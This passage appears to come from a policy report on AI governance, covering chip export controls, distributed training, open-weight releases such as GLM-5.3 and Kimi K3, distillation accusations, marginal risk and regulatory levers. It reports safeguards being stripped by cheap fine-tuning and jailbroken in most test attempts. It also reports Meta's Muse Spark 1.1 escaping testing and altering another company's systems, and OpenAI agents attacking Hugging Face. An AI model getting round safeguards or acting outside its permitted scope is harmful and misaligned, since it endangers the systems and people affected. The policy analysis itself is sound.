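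Smuggling weakens the chip controls. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That many chips in one building would have come close to Colossus. But smugglers supply many separate buyers, and a frontier training run needs its chips connected, with spare parts and technical support. The wide range is also a problem, because compute governance depends on regulators knowing where chips are, and a regulator who can't tell 10,000 missing chips from 300,000 doesn't know. Requiring chips to report their rough location would help, and so would more inspectors.

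Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries without smuggling anything. The Fable dispute involves the same legal gap, since using a chip over the internet may not count as receiving an export.

**Foreign developers** are a more serious limit. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that three years of chip controls have backfired by pushing China to build cheaper models and give them away. They report that Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, to roughly 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026. This shows the models are popular with programmers who shop around on price. It is weak evidence about who has the most capable model, and it leaves out the far larger number of people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly.

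A narrowing gap does not prove that the controls failed, because nobody can observe how China would have done with unlimited chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. But when Washington later allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying it so that they would use Chinese chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype of the lithography machine that only ASML sells, although the prototype had not yet made working chips. The controls have probably slowed China, but they have also given it a strong reason to build a supply chain that no foreign government can cut.

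Even a somewhat weaker foreign model may weaken the effect of controls on hosted models. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* judges that Chinese models are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon but reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does. American controls can delay access to the most advanced abilities but can't do much to restrict the rest.

Training also keeps getting cheaper. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $125 million in two years and $16 million in four, even if chips did not improve. In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million. That figure excluded earlier research and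 experiments, and the run used Nvidia chips designed to comply with the 2022 export limits.

Pilz, Heim and Brown pointed out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that cheaper training lets more people build a model with any given ability, but also lets the companies with the most chips go further. Control over chips can therefore keep working for the most advanced models while it fails for abilities that were at the frontier a few years earlier. It gives a government time, which the government has to use, for example to repair software or prepare for an attack.

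**Training over many sites** could make data centres harder to find. Developers usually put chips in one place because ordinary training requires them to exchange data constantly. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method that cuts communication about 500-fold by having separate groups of chips train for hundreds of steps before sharing their updates. Large companies spread out mainly because no single site can get enough electricity. Microsoft, for example, has linked data centres in Wisconsin and Georgia. This hardly weakens government control, since Microsoft still buys the chips, signs the power contracts and is subject to American courts.

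A run shared among volunteers over the internet would be another matter, because it has no owner to order about. The largest one reported by March 2026 was Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights that its participants trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. The usual approximation for training compute is six operations per weight per token:

6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

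Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, an older model, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, roughly a thousand times as many. It also estimates that the compute used in internet-based training runs grew about twentyfold a year from 2020 to 2025, against about fivefold for frontier models. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink fourfold a year and close in about five years. That assumption is generous, because the early runs were tiny and matching the frontier would mean persuading the owners of hundreds of thousands of expensive chips to lend them to a stranger's model when they could rent them out.

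## Open-weight models: what can be controlled after release

Volunteers can't yet train anything close to a frontier model, so the strongest downloadable models come from companies that train them in ordinary data centres and then give the weights away. In June the Commerce Department stopped the public from using Fable 5 by writing to Anthropic. If Anthropic had already published the weights, the same letter would have done very little to stop people from using the model.

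The claim that AI can't be governed is strongest for open-weight models. A Lawfare columnist makes the current version of this claim, calling the effort to keep dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". The columnist wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. That would mean putting less effort into guardrails and export bans, and more into securing computer systems.

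### Why nobody can recall a published model

Like a copy of PGP, a downloaded model can run without an internet connection or any contact with its developer, so the developer loses control over it. An early example came in March 2023, when someone posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model on the message board 4chan, about a week after Meta had started sharing them with approved researchers. Meta asked websites to remove the copies, but people kept sharing them.

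Copies also change as they spread, which can make them hard to trace. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, warned that a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The committees compared this to the cheap Huawei equipment that American telephone carriers bought. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment, although radios on towers are easier to find than renamed models.

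Developers protect their hosted models mainly by training them to refuse certain requests and by running separate filters on the requests and answers. Someone who runs a downloaded model can leave out the filters. The refusals are part of the weights, but the model still has the knowledge it learned to withhold, and a little further training can usually undo the refusals. The House committees put the cost at a few thousand dollars of computing. In some cases it takes only minutes, according to MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*.

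Attackers may not need to remove the safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the model that the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released in August 2026. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts but never worked on the safeguarded Claude models the researchers tested. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai.

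A developer can try to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has no hidden knowledge for anyone to recover. This is more promising for biology than for hacking, because finding a flaw in a program to exploit it takes much the same skill as finding it to fix it.

Permanence is also a large part of an open-weight release's appeal. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 in one evening, but nobody can take GLM-5.3 away from a hospital that has downloaded it.

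### How far the comparison with PGP holds

GLM-5.3 is far larger than PGP, but its size is only a minor obstacle to copying it. PGP fitted on a floppy disk. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At two bytes each, the weights take up 640 gigabytes, or about 440,000 floppy disks. A connection that carries one gigabit a second can still transfer them in under an hour and a half.

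The hardware needed to run GLM-5.3 is a more serious obstacle. The encryption program PGP ran on the home computers of its day, whereas GLM-5.3 needs far more memory than most home computers have. Rounding each weight to four bits shrinks the file to about 160 gigabytes, with some loss of quality, and three data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can then hold it. At $2 an hour per chip, renting them would cost $6 an hour, which any criminal group can afford. However, an attack that uses thousands of copies at once needs far more chips, and a cloud company might notice a customer renting that many.

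The biggest difference between encryption software and open-weight models is how many people can produce them. One programmer wrote the first version of PGP, and by 1999 researchers had counted hundreds of foreign encryption products. Training a model near the frontier takes thousands of chips and a specialised team, so the leading publishers of open weights are a few companies, such as Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, and Meta in the United States. Governments can control new open-weight models by regulating these companies, but most of the best models fall under the Chinese government's control. The House committees cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, the supply of new open models near the frontier would shrink greatly, whatever American law said.

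Most users get open weights from a few hosting sites, above all Hugging Face, or run them on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All of these companies have to obey American law. But users can also share the files between their own computers through BitTorrent, as they did with Llama, or download them from Chinese hosting sites. Removing a model from Hugging Face would therefore deter many businesses but few determined attackers.

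Wide use of encryption mainly protects people. Criminals can use it to hide messages from the police, but not to break into a bank. A capable AI model can help a bank find its own weaknesses and can also help a thief exploit them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes how Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, as part of its defence when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. A few months later, someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks within days. The House committees, citing public reports, say that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China powered by a DeepSeek model. PGP's defenders could argue that everyone is safer when everyone has strong encryption, but defenders of open-weight models can't simply assume that giving everyone these models makes everyone safer.

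### Kimi K3 and the open-weights letter

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports that even sceptics rated it "pretty much on par" with the best public models from early that year. Four days later, news broke that the Trump administration was again considering ways to stop American companies from using Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials were looking at procurement limits and cybersecurity warnings, which could discourage their use without an outright ban.

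On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, which means training K3 on Fable's answers. He said Moonshot had run a "sophisticated internal platform" to do this and switched access methods to avoid detection. He also said it had used servers in Thailand with GB300s, advanced Nvidia chips that American companies may not sell to Chinese firms, "likely to train its AI models" (quoted in *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026)). The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions and said that "open source is not open season on American IP". He also mentioned the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply.

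Some of this was plausible. Anthropic had already reported that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. But *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers complained about a lack of evidence, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) questions whether there was enough time to copy Fable 5. Because of the June shutdown, the public had had access to Fable 5 for less than three weeks when K3 launched. A company can train an existing model on another model's answers fairly quickly, so the timing doesn't refute Kratsios, but it makes it unlikely that copying Fable 5 accounts for most of what K3 can do.

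Stout noticed that neither accusation was about publishing weights. A Chinese company could also use fraudulent accounts and smuggled chips to build a closed model. The weights may not have been public at the time, since *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable* (The News International, 2026) reported on 22 July that K3 was expected to go public by 27 July.

The industry replied on 24 July with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Techdirt credits Nvidia with organising it, while Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft. The first 25 signatories asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on downloadable AI models" and didn't directly mention China or Moonshot. They compared the debate to fears about open-source software in the 1980s, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Fortune*. None of the 25 sold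 access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, and Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models.

Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports, and by 2 August there were 235 signatories. Days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI and Anthropic as sharing a cautious position. OpenAI still had concerns, and in August its president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with cyber skills close to the best available.

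Anthropic didn't sign, and Dario Amodei said in a company statement that it had never called for a ban on open weights and that models without dangerous abilities were a public good. He agreed with the signatories that open weights help competition and give customers more control. But he rejected their claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He also thought stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

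### What the government had done by December

None of this led to a ban. In June, an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off because officials wanted to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by October the government had listed nobody over distillation and had issued no comprehensive policy on it. In April, a House committee had approved a bill to identify and sanction companies that use distillation to copy American models, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, but the bill lapses in January unless Congress passes it.

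The government's firmest actions concerned chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also restricts chip sales to five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Thailand. Overseas data centres serving Chinese companies must also identify their end users (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). On 24 November the Commerce Department added an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore and six companies linked to Megaspeed, a computing provider, to the Entity List. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) attributes the listings to the risk that the companies would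 divert chips, rather than to anything they had published.

For the models themselves, the government relied on testing and persuasion. On 23 July, American and British testers at CAISI and UK AISI published an early study of K3's hacking abilities, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In November the administration was considering whether to make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) calls the disclosure proposal a "name and shame" approach and notes that it was unclear whether it was gaining support.

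The law partly explains this restraint. As Stout notes, an Entity List designation restricts what Americans may supply to a company, but doesn't stop them from downloading what it publishes. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025 and still released GLM-5.3 for anyone to use. Export rules generally exempt freely published software. The emergency-powers statute behind many sanctions exempts informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok in 2020. Congress could change these statutes, but it would face the unsettled question of whether weights are speech.

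### Whether open weights slow progress

The first argument for open-weight models is that they increase competition. If anyone can run a good model, a company that dislikes its supplier's prices can rent chips and run one itself. The letter's signatories added that competition spreads from models to clouds, chips and applications, and that customers keep control of their own data. Mike Masnick of Techdirt compares open-weight models to Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet. He expects one of them to become the standard foundation for new software, and warns that American restrictions would guarantee that it is foreign.

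Dean Ball, who now works for OpenAI, argued after K3's release that open weights are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. Suppose a model costs $1.2 billion to train and earns $300 million a month above its running costs until a free substitute appears. The developer needs four months to recover its training costs. If a rival usually releases an equally good open-weight model within three months, investors may never fund the developer's next model. Ball thought a world dominated by open weights would end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure.

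Stout answers that companies can make money from products and services built on a free one. Google built Android on Linux, and cloud companies built large businesses on it. He also says Ball contradicts himself, because the frontier can't be valuable if free models are about to destroy the reason to invest in it. This charge seems unfair, because an invention can be worth a great deal to society while its inventor earns too little from it, which is why patents exist.

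But Ball's prediction hasn't come true so far. Investment in AI infrastructure reached hundreds of billions of dollars in 2026, even as open models improved. Many customers evidently pay for the best model even when a slightly weaker one is free. "Decelerationist" is only a criticism if faster progress is better. Someone who shares Amodei's wish to slow frontier AI development might see a slowdown as a point in favour of open weights.

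The debate over Chinese prices is an ordinary trade dispute. The House committees argue that state support lets Chinese developers undercut American ones, and that customers who come to depend on the Chinese models will pay more later. Stout doubts this, because a company that sells below cost must eventually raise prices to profit, which is hard to do with something it has given away. The committees reply that some new licences already make large commercial users negotiate separate terms. Both have a point, because Z.ai can charge for its next model, but it released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use that version commercially for free and keep it indefinitely.

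### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the danger that a release adds to the existing danger. Suppose hackers carry out 100 serious break-ins a year with existing tools, and would carry out 120 with a new open model. The marginal risk is 20 break-ins a year. If defenders use the same model to prevent 15 others, the net increase is 5. If another company will publish an equally good model in six months, blocking this release prevents only two or three.

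In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, applied this test in a report to President Biden, comparing open-weight models with closed models and with older technology such as search engines. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and be ready to act. At the time, AI models were much worse at hacking than they are now.

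The test also helps in judging alarming demonstrations. A researcher at the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model without guardrails how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and MacCarthy reports that it answered. This shows that the guardrails were gone, but not that the answer was correct or added anything to what a biologist could find in a library.

Current estimates put open-weight models a few months behind closed ones. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed in general ability by an average of four months since January 2026. UK AISI reported in July that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, performed about as well at hacking as an Anthropic model from February on short tasks and one from the previous November on longer ones. It therefore estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier open models. CAISI, the American testing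 body, also judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed US models.

GLM-5.3 was a larger step. Fasano and colleagues found that it could build complete cyberattacks on its own, as could Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months before and given only to selected defenders. The House committees concluded that Chinese models were no longer "safely six months behind". Yet Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. A difference of a month or two matters less than what the model can do. A six-month lag is harmless for spreadsheet skills, but it may give defenders far too little time if they need a year to repair the software that a model can break into.

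Comparing an open model with the best closed one can also understate the danger of releasing it. A hacker can't freely use the best closed model, because its developer filters requests and bans accounts. The relevant comparison is with what the hacker could otherwise get, which may be an older open model. By this standard, GLM-5.3 probably added more risk than its lag behind the best models suggests, since the older GLM-5.2 was considerably weaker.

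Marginal risk has another weakness as a standard when releases come quickly. If each of ten models adds 10 percent to the harm that existed before it, no single model looks decisive, but together they multiply the harm by about 2.6. Regulators need to compare a new model with those available at a fixed earlier date, as well as with the most recent release.

Defenders of openness can reply that protection accumulates too. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Amodei similarly argues that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. For software, the balance depends on how quickly the owners of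 vulnerable systems install patches, which differs widely between a technology company and a rural water plant.

### Whether restrictions displace the risk

Restricting open models may move the risk elsewhere. If Congress forbids American companies to publish a model, hackers will download a Chinese one. Law-abiding researchers and small security firms will lose a useful tool or pay for a closed service. More of the world will then build on models that American officials cannot inspect or influence, so the total danger could stay the same or grow. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) argues similarly that an American ban on Chinese models would handicap American researchers while everyone else kept access. Moving users to closed models is also risky because these can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", as the letter's signatories put it.

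The argument is very strong against a ban on using a model that is already public. It is weaker against delaying the release of a model that is well ahead of its substitutes, because hackers would have to use something worse for at least a few months. Suppose 100 hackers would have used the new model, and 80 of them switch to a foreign model that is half as useful. The delay has removed 60 percent of the help they would have received. If all 100 switch to a foreign model that is 95 percent as useful, the delay has removed only 5 percent. Whether a restriction does more good than harm depends largely on the gap between the new model and its substitutes, which changes with every release.

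### The levers that remain

**Review before release** is the most direct option, because one company still holds the only copy. Z.ai, an open-weight developer, held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August to strengthen the model's safeguards, and gave selected security partners early access (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Fasano and colleagues later got past the safeguards easily, so the delay seems to have helped more by warning defenders than by strengthening the safeguards.

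MacCarthy wants the government to review open and closed models under the same rules, and sees no reason why publishing a model's weights should excuse it from the tests a closed one would face. The administration's voluntary programme apparently leaves out open models. His example is Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during testing through a configuration error and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of that model's successor, Muse Spark 1.2.

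The usual objection to reviewing an open model's safeguards is that users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, by training them further or by distilling them. This reply is not very convincing, because the developer of a closed model controls any further training it offers and can watch for distillation. A better answer is that examiners should test an open model with its safeguards removed, since that is the version attackers will use.

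The same tests will affect open and closed models differently. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can add filters and still sell it, but the developer of an open model may have no remedy except to keep the weights private. Amodei, who favours mandatory testing for all sufficiently capable models, can truthfully say that he opposes a ban on open weights as a category. Masnick can still reasonably suspect that the policy would stop the release of the most capable open models. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the danger is real, which Amodei wants testing to settle. He accepts that the testing would have to be global and would need China's agreement.

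Hosting sites and cloud providers can limit the spread of a model that has failed a review. MacCarthy argues that a ban enforced through them would drive dangerous models underground, where ordinary companies would not go. He compares the claim that only criminals would keep such models to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. The comparison is imperfect because model files, unlike guns, can be copied for free. Illegal images are a closer match, since they are also files, and laws against them reduce their circulation without ending it. Reducing circulation is valuable when harm rises with the number of users, but it helps much less when one skilled group can use a single copy to attack a power grid.

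**Restrictions on chips and access to closed models** can affect future open models, but not those already released. Amodei thinks chip controls are the most efficient way to slow China's developers, and CNAS (2026), a security think tank, wants Washington to "go on offense" against those developers. Stout thinks chip controls are expensive and only cause delays. He would rather have American laboratories police their own services, since they can see suspicious accounts, payments and patterns of requests long before a regulator can. Zhou reports that Anthropic took such a step in October by limiting users' ability to edit a conversation's history, which had helped people extract the model's reasoning. If distillation brings Chinese models to within months of the frontier, as Amodei believes, better security at closed laboratories would also slow open models. Stout's approach needs no new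 licensing law, and the companies that benefit would pay for it.

Procurement rules let a government refuse to buy products that contain a particular model, and disclosure rules would press private buyers to do the same. The House committees' recommendations include building an American alternative and knowing what is running on American systems. Such measures address dependence on China and possible hidden flaws in the software that hospitals and banks use. They don't affect criminals, who don't rely on government contracts.

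**Liability** has a similar limit. A court can make an American company pay if it carelessly runs an unsafe model, and might hold an American developer responsible for publishing one. Collecting from a Chinese developer with no assets in the United States would be much harder. The MIT licence also disclaims all responsibility for harm. This can bind people who accept the licence, but not third parties, such as the patients of a hospital attacked using the model. The threat of lawsuits therefore makes lawful businesses more careful about what they use and publish, but doesn't affect most of the people who would misuse a model.

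Once a model is public, the main remaining defence is to repair the systems it could attack. Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview in April and says they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 appeared. They had this head start only because Anthropic had kept the weights private, so even the Lawfare columnist's preferred policy works better when someone can control the first release.
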